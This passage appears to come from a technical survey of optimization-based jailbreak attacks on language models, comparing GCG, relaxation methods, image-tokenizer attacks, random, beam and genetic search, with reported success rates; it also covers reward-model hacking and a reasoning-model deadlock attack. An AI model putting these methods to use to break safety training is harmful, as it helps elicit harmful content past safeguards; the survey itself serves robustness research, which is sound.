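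GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in where it tests replacements. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. GCG can therefore make its change wherever it helps most, whereas AutoPrompt wastes the step if the position it picked already holds a good token.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG and AutoPrompt using the same number of evaluations. They tried to elicit exact harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long and 16 on average, from models trained not to write such things. With 20 free tokens, GCG produced the exact string in 88 percent of cases on Vicuna and 57 percent on Llama 2. AutoPrompt succeeded in 25 and 3 percent, and two methods based on continuous relaxation never succeeded. With GCG, then, 20 free tokens usually controlled about 16. That is far more than Fort's eight-to-one ratio would allow, although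 ordinary sentences take less information to select than his random tokens.

They also optimized a single suffix for 25 harmful requests at once. On Llama 2, it worked for 84 percent of 100 new requests from the same collection, while suffixes optimized for one request each worked only 56 percent of the time. A suffix that has to work for only one request should be easier to find, so many of the single-request failures probably came from the search or its objective, not from a lack of working suffixes.

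### How much the gradient contributes

GCG's success may not come from the gradient, because GCG also runs the model 512 times per step and keeps the best result. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2024) tested the gradient separately in *Functional Homotopy*. For 20 harmful requests and four suffix positions each, they tried every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by true loss. They compared this ranking with the gradient's ranking, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for a random one. On four models, the gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517. For images, the corresponding score is typically above 0.90.

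Two other measurements also show little relation between a token's gradient rank and its actual effect. Among the tokens GCG shortlisted, *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found an agreement of 0.044 between the predicted and true rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, the swaps that improved the result were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranks.

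Yet a slightly better ranking can matter when a search tests hundreds of candidates at a time. If 1 in 1,000 random swaps lowers the loss, a batch of 512 contains at least one such swap about 40 percent of the time. If the gradient raises the share to 2 in 1,000, that chance becomes about 64 percent, although the two rankings would look almost equally bad.

Wang and colleagues also ran complete attacks with randomly chosen swaps instead of a shortlist chosen using the gradient. Computing the gradient made each step take 85 percent longer, so 500 steps of GCG took about as long as 900 steps with random swaps.

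| Model | GCG, 500 steps | Random swaps, 500 steps | Random swaps, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |

They concluded that choosing swaps with gradients is only marginally better than choosing them at random. Their results on Llama 3 support this, since random swaps did slightly better in roughly the same time. But on Llama 2, GCG did 16 points better. On two weaker models, Mistral and Vicuna, both methods succeeded almost every time.

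The second premise is therefore wrong as stated, but the gradient helps much less on text than on images. An attacker can follow an image gradient for many steps, while a text gradient only somewhat improves the batch of token swaps to test. Most of the progress on text comes from the testing, so an attacker without gradients loses less than the comparison with images suggests.

### What later versions changed

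Several later methods tried to improve the filter. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, studied how the gradient flows back through the model. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, a skip connection carries the input forward unchanged, and a module computes something to add to it. The gradient flows back along both paths, and in most blocks of Llama 2 the two contributions weakened each other because they pointed in partly opposite directions.

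To find out whether the skip connections or the modules mattered more, they changed one token of a finished suffix and recorded the new internal values on each path. They then put these values into a run with the original suffix, one path at a time. Changes on the skip connections affected the loss far more. When they scaled down the gradient from the modules, GCG's rate of exact matches with the target on Llama 2 rose from 54 to 72 percent, with no noticeable extra computation. Adding a second technique borrowed from image attacks raised it to 87 percent. The model had not changed, so the search was responsible for the earlier failures in these cases.

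Faster-GCG corrects for distance more directly, by adding a penalty proportional to the distance between the two embeddings. In the toy example, the estimated changes in loss are $-2$ for the token at 1 and $-6$ for the token at 3. A penalty of 3 per unit of distance turns them into 1 and 3, which puts the better token first. In real shortlists, the penalty raised the agreement with the true ranking from 0.044 to 0.285. Faster-GCG also samples more often from the top of the list and never tests the same suffix twice, whereas about 6 percent of GCG's evaluations were repeats. Together these changes cut the evaluations per attack from 256,000 to 32,000. With 32,000 evaluations, Faster-GCG succeeded in 78.1 percent of cases on average over five models, and in 88.7 percent on Qwen3.5-4B, a model from February 2026.

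Other versions try to make more progress with each step. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) changes several tokens at once. The method ranks the single swaps it has tested by true loss, then builds new candidates from the best swap, the best two, the best three and so on. It tests these candidates and keeps the best. On Llama 2, with at most 1,000 steps, this raised the success rate from 54 to 72 percent and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 418. The reported timings work out to about 46 minutes per request before the change and 38 after it. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) uses the gradient to choose positions as well as tokens. It reports that the most successful swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient entry was positive,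 so its method changes only those positions.

Jia and colleagues also describe two earlier variants. One adds momentum by combining the current gradient with those of previous steps, so a single misleading gradient matters less. The other, Probe-Sampling, uses a small draft model to screen candidates with less computation before the target model tests them. It relies more on the draft model when the two models' predictions agree more closely.

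*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation in each step by leaving out backpropagation. It uses a linear formula, trained to predict the gradient from internal values that the model already computes during an ordinary run. Each model and type of target needs its own formula, but the method then produces 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. The success rate stayed about the same, at 50.9 percent compared with 49.4 percent for the exact gradient on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4 percent compared with 17.2 percent on Llama 2. This is consistent with the gradient being a weak filter, because a rough prediction should have done worse if the exact gradient were a precise guide.

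Wang and colleagues use gradients to change the model's weights, which can move in small steps, instead of the text. Their method, functional homotopy, first fine-tunes a copy of the model so that it gradually stops refusing, saving versions along the way. It then attacks the weakest version with random token swaps, starts from the resulting suffix to attack the next stronger version, and works back to the original model. Consecutive versions differ little, so a suffix that works on one is usually close to one that works on the next. They report almost complete success on Llama 2, where GCG had reached 63.5 percent after 1,000 steps. Discreteness offers little protection against this method, because it takes gradient steps only in the continuous space of weights. However, the attacker must be able to retrain the model, and someone who can do that has already removed the refusals from the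 copy.

These gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different requests, numbers of steps and judges. Those differences made plain GCG's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 range from about 17 to 64 percent. A fair ranking would have to give every method the same computation and the same targets, as researchers have since done with attack algorithms written by AI agents.

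### Larger models and falling success

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate was 62.6 percent on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9 percent on one with 1 billion and 4.0 percent on one with 20 billion. If this trend reflects real robustness, discreteness could protect large models even though it failed to protect small ones.

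The comparison can't establish that, because the three models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS) come from different companies and had different safety training. Models of similar size can differ just as much. Ciosek and colleagues measured a success rate of 49.4 percent for plain GCG on Qwen2.5-3B and 5.0 percent on the newer Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues also tested only 100 candidates in each of 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a twelfth of the number in the original GCG. Wang and colleagues found that doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 44.5 to 59.0 percent, so even 500 steps had missed many working suffixes.

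Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes, which make good suffixes harder to find. If so, the difficulty lies in the search, and a better optimizer could overcome it.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives better evidence for an effect of size. It ran GCG on Pythia models of different sizes, which belong to one family and so differ less in other ways. On four of six tasks, including spam detection and the classification of film reviews, extra attack computation generally increased the success rate less on larger models. On the other two, size made almost no difference. GCG therefore seems to need more computation to attack larger models on some tasks. Because the experiment used only one optimizer, it doesn't show whether larger models have fewer adversarial texts or whether GCG is just worse at finding them.

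A third explanation is that the search meets its objective, but the objective is the wrong one. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a GCG suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests got two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to answer instead of refusing. But their answers were about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, and scored below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with a suffix optimized for it, scored 0.28. Zou and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a suffix can make an agreeable opening likely simply by causing the model to ignore the request.

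The objective may matter even more for GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a forced opening may have little influence on the final reply. The attack succeeded on 12.3 percent of requests for harmful code, three times its rate on the general requests, with the same model and optimizer. Changing the target text can also help. When Jia and colleagues combined a different target text and a better starting suffix with their multiple swaps, their success rate on Llama 2 rose from 72 percent to nearly 100 percent, and it was also nearly 100 percent on the other three models they tested.

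## Relaxing tokens into continuous variables and rounding back

Continuous relaxation lets an attacker optimize text by following the gradient in many small steps, as on images, instead of making the large changes that come from swapping one token for another. The attacker replaces each token of the suffix with an adjustable mixture of tokens, adjusts the mixtures to lower the loss, and then turns each mixture back into one real token.

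A mixture at position $i$ consists of $V$ shares $p_{i1}, \ldots, p_{iV}$, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The model receives the average of the token embeddings $e(j)$, weighted by these shares:

$$e(p_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{ij}\, e(j)$$

The set of all mixtures is the probability simplex. Each corner is a one-hot vector, which gives one token the whole share and so represents a real token. A user can't type a mixture of 0.6 "tea" and 0.4 "rain", but the model can compute with it, and the loss changes smoothly as the shares change. Unlike a freely adjustable vector, a mixture shows which tokens it consists of.

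The relaxed problem can be much easier than the original. *MEMSAD* (2026), which studies attacks that plant texts in an AI agent's memory, compares the two for a simplified encoder. An attacker who can adjust a vector freely can quickly compute the smallest change that makes it similar enough to a target, at least within any region where the encoder is linear. In the worst case, the original problem is hard only because the attacker must use whole tokens.

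### The rounding gap

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings at $e = 0$ and $e = 2$, and the loss is $(e-1)^2$. Each token has a loss of 1. A mixture that gives the share $p$ to the second token has the embedding $2p$, so its loss is

$$(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

The half-and-half mixture solves the relaxed problem perfectly, with a loss of 0, but the attacker has to submit one of the two tokens, and the loss goes back up to 1. This rise is the rounding gap, and here it cancels the attacker's entire gain.

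One remedy is to penalize mixing. The term $4\lambda p(1-p)$ is zero for real tokens and largest for the even mixture. Adding it gives

$$(2p-1)^2 + 4\lambda p(1-p) = 1 - 4(1-\lambda)\,p(1-p)$$

The half-and-half mixture remains the best choice while $\lambda$ is below 1, with a total of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ all mixtures are equally good, and above 1 the two real tokens are best. As the penalty grows, the optimum therefore jumps from the half-and-half mixture to the tokens instead of moving gradually toward one. Which token gradient descent then reaches depends on which side of one half it was on, so it could settle on the worse token if one were slightly better than the other.

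The penalty closes the gap by raising the total for mixtures. It can't lower the loss of a real token, which is still 1.

### Sampling and projecting

GBDA, which *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* introduced in 2021, treats the shares as probabilities. The attacker optimizes a table of scores $\Theta_{ij}$, one for each token $j$ at each position $i$. During the optimization, the model receives random mixtures with the shares

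$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

where each $g_{ij}$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, the token with the highest sum of score and random number takes almost the whole share, so each mixture is close to a real token. The formula is still smooth in $\Theta$, which lets the attacker compute gradients. At the end, the attacker draws whole texts from the probabilities and tests them until one works.

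This worked on classifiers. GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model trained here to sort news stories by topic, from 95.1 to 2.5 percent. The best earlier attack, which used no gradients, had left it at 10.6 percent. But GBDA did badly against chatbots, and it missed most of the solutions that Carlini and colleagues had found by brute force. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out that although the random numbers make each draw look like a single token, nothing pushes the underlying probabilities to favor one token. Different draws can then give different texts, and some may not work.

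PEZ, by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, works with real tokens throughout the search. It keeps a continuous copy of the suffix and repeats three steps:

1. Find the real token nearest to each vector in the copy.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient at those real tokens.
3. Use that gradient to move the continuous copy.

The earlier example with *tea* at (0, 0), *rain* at (1.9, 0) and *salt* at (1, 0.8) shows what the copy is for. There, rounding to the nearest word undid every small step. PEZ doesn't round the copy, so the steps add up. With a step size of 0.1, the gradient at *tea* moves the copy 0.2 to the right each time. After five steps it is at (1, 0), and the nearest word is *salt*. The gradient at *salt* then pushes the copy down to (1, −0.64), where the nearest word is *rain*, the best of the three. (The next step leads back to *tea*, so an attacker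 should keep a record of the best word so far.)

Wen and colleagues took the idea from training neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had worked better than rounding after each step. They used PEZ mainly to find short descriptions of pictures for an image generator. On one set of pictures, images made from eight-token descriptions scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. A specialized tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of phrases scored 0.707. Eight freely adjustable vectors scored only 0.408. Wen and colleagues had optimized these vectors on a separate scoring model, and they didn't carry over well to the generator, although both models use the same text encoder.

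The relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA never produced an exact target string in the July 2023 tests of GCG. Even when any harmful answer to a single request counted as a success, their success rate was at most 11 percent on Vicuna and 0 percent on Llama 2.

### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

In February 2024, Geisler and colleagues applied the standard image attack to the shares themselves. Each step of their method has four parts.

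First, the attacker moves all the shares against the gradient. Some may then be negative, and they may no longer add up to 1. A projection fixes this by subtracting the same number from every share and setting negative results to zero. For example, it turns 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 into 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. This removes unpromising tokens from the mixture.

Next, a second projection limits how mixed the remaining shares may be. Geisler and colleagues measure this by the Gini index,

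$$1 - \sum_{j} p_{ij}^2$$

which is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many. For two tokens it equals $2p(1-p)$, which has the same shape as the penalty in the toy example. If a mixture exceeds the limit, the projection moves it away from the even mixture. A limit of 0.32 would change shares of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2.

Finally, the method takes the token with the largest share at each position, runs the model on this real text and keeps the best text so far. An attacker who does this at every step knows the true loss, even when the loss of the mixture is lower.

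On Vicuna, with 60 seconds of computing time per request, this method succeeded on 87 percent of requests, GCG on 83 percent and GBDA on 40 percent. Across Geisler and colleagues' experiments, it matched GCG in as little as a tenth of the time. It is faster partly because it runs the model only a few times per step, while GCG tests hundreds of candidates, and partly because it processes 25 requests at once and the times are averages per request.

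On one example, the projections reduced the possible tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about ten. The limit on mixing was meant to close the rounding gap, but the average loss was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it, a difference smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They also report that the method could take many steps to find a better real text, so good mixtures were still much easier to find than good texts.

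### Reducing the mixture as the search succeeds

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded freely optimized mixtures, because these usually spread their shares over many tokens. Their method, ADC, limits the number of tokens in each mixture and lowers the limit as the search succeeds. After each step, it keeps only the $S$ largest shares at each position, where

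$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model still gets wrong})$$

With ten wrong target tokens, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With three, it is about 20. When the model gets every target token right, $S$ is 1 and each mixture has to become a real token. Otherwise, $S$ is usually not a whole number, so ADC gives different positions different limits. For example, with one wrong token, $S$ is about 2.7, so in a suffix of 20 tokens, 14 positions keep three tokens and six keep two.

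Hu and colleagues compared this rule with fixed limits. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

With a limit of one, the search cannot move through mixtures of tokens. With a limit of three, the mixtures never have to become single tokens, which probably explains why the search failed completely on Llama 2, although the same limit did not hurt performance on Vicuna. The adaptive rule worked on both models.

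The success rate also depended heavily on momentum from earlier gradients. Without it, ADC succeeded on only 4.0 percent of requests on Llama 2. Hu and colleagues explain that a single gradient may help little once each mixture contains few tokens. Swap search has the same difficulty, but a relaxation lets the attacker add up many weak gradients before choosing a token.

GCG used slightly more computation than ADC and succeeded on 53.8 percent of the same requests to Llama 2. It took an average of 20.6 minutes per request, compared with 11.1 for ADC. On exact target strings, however, ADC reached only 32.6 percent on Llama 2, compared with 41.3 percent for GCG. A combined version, which ends with a short run of GCG if the relaxation hasn't succeeded, reached 75.4 percent with two-thirds of GCG's computation. This suggests that relaxation is good at finding a promising region and swap search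 is good at finding a successful attack within it. AI agents later built their own attack algorithms based on ADC.

The combined version also succeeded on 26.5 percent of requests to a Zephyr model trained to resist token-level attacks, while GCG succeeded on 0 percent. The training would have looked completely effective if it had been tested only with GCG.

### Multiplying instead of projecting

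Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, use an update that never leaves the simplex. Instead of adding a correction to each share, they multiply it by a positive factor and then divide by the total:

$$p_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{p_{ij}\,\exp(-\eta\, G_{ij})}{\sum_{v} p_{iv}\,\exp(-\eta\, G_{iv})}$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the gradient for the share $p_{ij}$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gradients of 1, 0 and −1, and $\eta = 1$, the new shares are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The shares can't become negative, and they always add up to 1.

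Biswas and colleagues prove that a basic version of the update converges to a point where the gradient is zero, provided the loss is smooth enough. The theorem doesn't address the rounding gap, since the gradient is also zero at the half-and-half mixture in the toy example. They deal with the gap by adding two terms to the loss. One is the negative logarithm of the largest share at each position, which reaches zero when a single token holds the whole share. The other involves the entropy of the mixture and, as they write it, rewards spreading the shares across tokens, so the sharpening must come from the first term. Like Geisler and colleagues, they test the rounded text at every step.

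They ran four methods for the same number of steps on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. On average across the models, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 41.6 percent of requests, GCG on 35.8 percent and the method of Geisler and colleagues on 26.7 percent. The fourth method, which optimizes free vectors and rounds them to the nearest tokens only at the end, succeeded on 19.0 percent.

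Biswas and colleagues got a weaker result for the method of Geisler and colleagues than the original paper did. On Falcon, for example, the method reached 25.0 percent and GCG reached 47.5 percent. This doesn't refute the original result, because Biswas and colleagues had to write the program themselves, as the original was not public, and a step of GCG takes far more computation than a step of any of the other methods. But it does show that whether the method matches GCG depends on the details of the implementation and on how much computation is allowed.

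These results count against the second premise, that gradients don't lead to adversarial texts. In 2023, attacks that followed gradients in small steps almost always failed once the result was rounded back to text. By 2024, such attacks often produced real text that worked on the same kinds of models. However, most of the tests used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing on newer models.

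### Images that pass through a discrete code

Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of bits, had posed the same problem for attacks on images. In a ten-level example from *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), the value 0.33 becomes 1110000000. The values 0.34 and 0.39 have the same code, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the network, and the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) reported that encoded networks classified 79.16 percent of small color photographs correctly under the strongest known white-box attack, compared with a previous best of 50.00 percent.

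*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recovered a usable gradient with a simple substitution. The attacker runs the model forward exactly as it is, encoding included, but replaces the encoding with a smooth function of similar shape when computing the gradient. If a step $g$ changes its input only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can even ignore it during backpropagation:

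$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps, but it still works. Accuracy with thermometer encoding alone fell to 0 percent. Buckman et al. had combined the encoding with training on adversarial images, which protects a network by other means. The paper examined nine defenses from the same conference and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Attacks of this kind broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

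PEZ applies the same formula to text, with $g$ as rounding to the nearest token. But the formula relies on $g(x)$ being close to $x$. This is true for rounded pixel values but often false for vectors rounded to tokens, which helps explain why the substitution defeated thermometer encoding while PEZ rarely succeeded against chatbots.

Some newer multimodal models also turn images into tokens. Chameleon, an open model family from Meta, computes 1,024 vectors from an image and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. The language model then processes these entries as it does words. Replacing a vector with its nearest entry has no useful gradient, so an attacker can't directly use gradients to optimize the image, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2023.

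In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) bypassed the codebook with a shortcut, a small differentiable network trained to imitate it. One version of the shortcut outputs an embedding directly, and the other outputs a mixture of image tokens. They optimized images through each version, then put the real codebook back.

| Shortcut used to optimize the image | Success with the shortcut in place | Success with the real codebook |
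|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Both attacks looked equally effective before rounding. After rounding, the attack that could use any embedding no longer worked at all, while the one that used mixtures of tokens kept two-thirds of its success.

Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks, since GCG succeeded on 63.8 percent of the same requests and took almost three times the computation. But they measured the images' success with the shortcut still in place. Against the unmodified model, the images would succeed on 47.5 percent of requests, below GCG's rate. The codebook gave some protection against this attack, though not against attacks through text.

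Later attacks on image tokenizers aimed at the vectors before the codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, look for a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that moves its vectors $h_i$ as far as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The codebook divides the space of vectors into cells, one for each entry. A vector that moves far enough crosses into another cell and becomes a different token. The attacker needs neither the codebook nor the language model, and in several cases attacking without them was almost as effective as attacking the whole system.

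Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked complete systems by backpropagating through the codebook step as if it left its input unchanged. A classifier built on the UniTok tokenizer was right on 84.1 percent of ordinary images, but on 0.0 percent when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. After they trained the tokenizer on attacked images, the classifier was right on up to 65.1 percent of attacked images. The tokenizer was just as discrete before this training, so the robustness came from the training. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) uses the same approach on sound, altering the recording to change the representation that the system then turns into tokens.

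Image and sound tokenizers give an attacker an advantage that text doesn't, because the attacker can submit a nearly continuous picture or recording and the system rounds it to tokens. Every altered picture is a valid input, and the attacker only has to push its vectors across a boundary between tokens. In a text attack, the mixture of tokens exists only in the attacker's own computation, and the attacker has to replace it with real tokens before submitting anything.

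### Hidden gradients and absent texts

When a relaxed attack fails after rounding, either the search missed a working text or none exists. We can't tell which from the size of the rounding gap. Suppose we add a third token to the toy vocabulary at $e = 1.5$, with a loss of 0.25. A search that reaches the half-and-half mixture of the tokens at 0 and 2 still has a loss of 0, and rounding to either token still raises it to 1. The gap is the same as before, but the search has now missed a better text, whereas none existed with only two tokens.

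*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists signs that a gradient is hidden. One is that random sampling finds adversarial inputs that gradient methods miss, as brute force did in the text cases where GBDA failed. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it may change the input. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure means the attack is flawed. This second sign is less reliable for text, because even an attacker who can choose every token has only finitely many suffixes of a given length.

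In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most striking failure of rounding. They optimized a single vector that makes a reasoning model keep second-guessing itself instead of finishing its answer. When they placed the vector before each of 50 math problems, one model reached the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2 percent of the time without it.

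When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the effect disappeared, and the loss returned to about its level before optimization. They then added random noise during optimization so that the vector would have to work over a wider area. It still worked with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embeddings, but not after rounding. Rounding every 300 steps didn't help either, because the loss jumped each time and the jumps didn't get smaller. Other measures of distance also failed. In the end, they wrote the vector into the model's embedding table under a trigger token, which requires control over the model that people download.

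These attempts all began with an optimized vector and looked for real tokens close to it. They are good evidence that nearby tokens don't share the vector's effect, but a token or sequence of tokens farther away might. An attacker could check every single token by testing the whole vocabulary. For longer sequences, a swap search or a relaxation that stays on the simplex would be a stronger test than rounding a free vector.

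Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) used such a relaxation on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution to a math problem. They added up to 100 tokens to flawed solutions and optimized them to raise the score, gradually increasing the penalty for mixing tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same tokens raised the scores of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. On the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the best result was a rise from 0.287 to 0.352. On a Qwen model of the same size, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

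Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to its scoring rule. A solution's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, so tokens that raise one step's score can make another step the new minimum. This could mean that no inserted text raises the solution's score much. But a search for higher scores that ends below its starting point has failed, so it is weak evidence about what a better search would find.

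Another experiment in the same study shows that the Qwen model has a different kind of exploitable weakness. Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to write solutions that the reward models would score highly. The trained models reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of the problems. Those trained against the Qwen model learned to write very little, which left few steps that could be wrong. This experiment and the relaxation don't measure the same thing, because the trained models could write the whole solution, while the relaxation could only add tokens to an existing one. But reinforcement learning found a weakness using only the reward model's scores, without its gradients.

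## Evolutionary and random search without gradients

An attacker can also search by changing real text and keeping the changes that lower the loss. This method requires only a score for each candidate. In the example with *tea*, *rain* and *salt*, the attacker measures the loss of all three words and picks *rain*. Every candidate is already text, so there is no rounding gap.

In principle, then, discreteness does not hinder these methods, but they need more evaluations. If one random swap in 10,000 lowers the loss, each improvement takes about 10,000 evaluations. A shortlist of swaps that raises the share to one in 100 cuts this to about 100, so an attack that needs 200 improvements takes about 20,000 evaluations instead of 2 million. A gradient can supply a shortlist, although the measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that it raises the share by much less than a hundredfold. A similar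 model or some knowledge of language can also supply one.

### Random changes

In random search, the attacker changes one or a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the score improves. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which tests a batch of random swaps at each step and continues with the best. RAILS is close to GCG without the gradient. It uses the model's output probabilities and starts from a random suffix, with no human-written text around it.

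With 250,000 evaluations each on Llama 2, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42 percent of requests and GCG on 45 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The full version reached 80 percent, mainly because of how it picks the final suffix. It tests 100 suffixes from the search to see which produce harmful replies. Half are those with the lowest losses, and half come from different stages of the search, because the lowest-loss suffixes are often near-copies that fail together. GCG had no such selection step, so the gap between 80 and 45 percent is not evidence that searching without gradients works better.

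Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, use the evaluations differently. They try one random replacement at each position, then test further replacements only where the loss fell most. When they forced Vicuna to output exact harmful strings, this version of GCG needed about half as many evaluations as the original. Without the gradient, it still did about 30 percent better than the original. On these figures, the gradient reduced the number of evaluations by roughly a third.

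Wang and colleagues had found a larger benefit on Llama 2, so how much the gradient helps on a given model seems to depend on the rest of the algorithm.

Searching by score also makes it easier to attack models with different tokenizers together. This is hard with gradients because each gradient refers to one model's vocabulary, but RAILS can score the same text on all the models. Suffixes that Nurlanov and colleagues optimized on three open models worked on 82.9 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 53.5 percent for suffixes from GCG, and on 51.2 percent of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 12.5 percent. On GPT-4 Turbo, their best combination of models reached only 22.0 percent, close to GCG's 19.5 percent.

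### Beam search

Beam search builds the suffix from left to right. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, a version that keeps a list of $k_1$ unfinished suffixes, called the beam. For each one, it samples $k_2$ next tokens from the model's predictions. It then scores all $k_1 \times k_2$ extended suffixes and keeps the best $k_1$. With $k_1 = k_2 = 10$, a 20-token suffix takes about 2,000 evaluations, less than a hundredth of the number GCG uses. Sampling from the model's predictions narrows the choice of tokens and keeps the text fairly readable.

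BEAST succeeded on 89 percent of requests to Vicuna with one minute of computing per request, while the best alternative reached 46 percent in the same time. But BEAST can't revise a token after adding it. *ADAPT* gives the example of a feature inside a model that responds only to the word "foo". A search that only appends would end up with "foo foo foo", even if changing the earlier words would work better. *ADAPT* therefore also inserts tokens in the middle, and uses beam search only to find starting points for a further search.

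In the comparison by Nurlanov and colleagues, BEAST reached only 12.2 percent on the same Vicuna model and 0 percent on Llama 2. Much of the difference on Vicuna may come from how success was judged. Sadasivan and colleagues looked for standard refusal phrases, while Nurlanov and colleagues used a classifier that counts only harmful and relevant answers as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when judged by keyword matching, but 2.7 percent when judged by a stricter evaluator.

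### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a form of evolutionary search that works on a whole population of candidates. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, start with 10 to 30 random suffixes and repeat four steps:

1. Score every suffix, and carry the best fifth over unchanged.
2. Selection: draw two suffixes at random and make the better one a parent.
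3. Crossover: cut two parents at the same random point and exchange the parts after the cut.
4. Mutation: replace randomly chosen tokens with random ones.

Crossover helps when different parts of a suffix contribute independently. On the combination lock with 20 dials, suppose one parent has the first ten dials right and another has the last ten. A cut in the middle produces a child with all 20 right, which would otherwise take ten separate improvements. But if two tokens work only as a pair, a cut between them destroys the pair.

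Lapid and colleagues saw only the model's replies, without probabilities. They scored each reply by converting it and a desired reply into vectors and measuring their similarity. With 50,000 to 150,000 queries, they found single suffixes that worked on most new requests. Average success rates were 94.0 to 95.5 percent on Vicuna and 97.8 to 98.7 percent on Llama 2, depending on the tool that produced the vectors.

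These rates are hard to compare with GCG's. The attackers told the model how to begin its answer if it had one, and they counted a reply as a success if it contained that opening and no refusal phrase. Llama 2's replies met this criterion on 16.3 percent of requests with no suffix. Tripling the number of queries also made almost no difference, which suggests that the task was easy.

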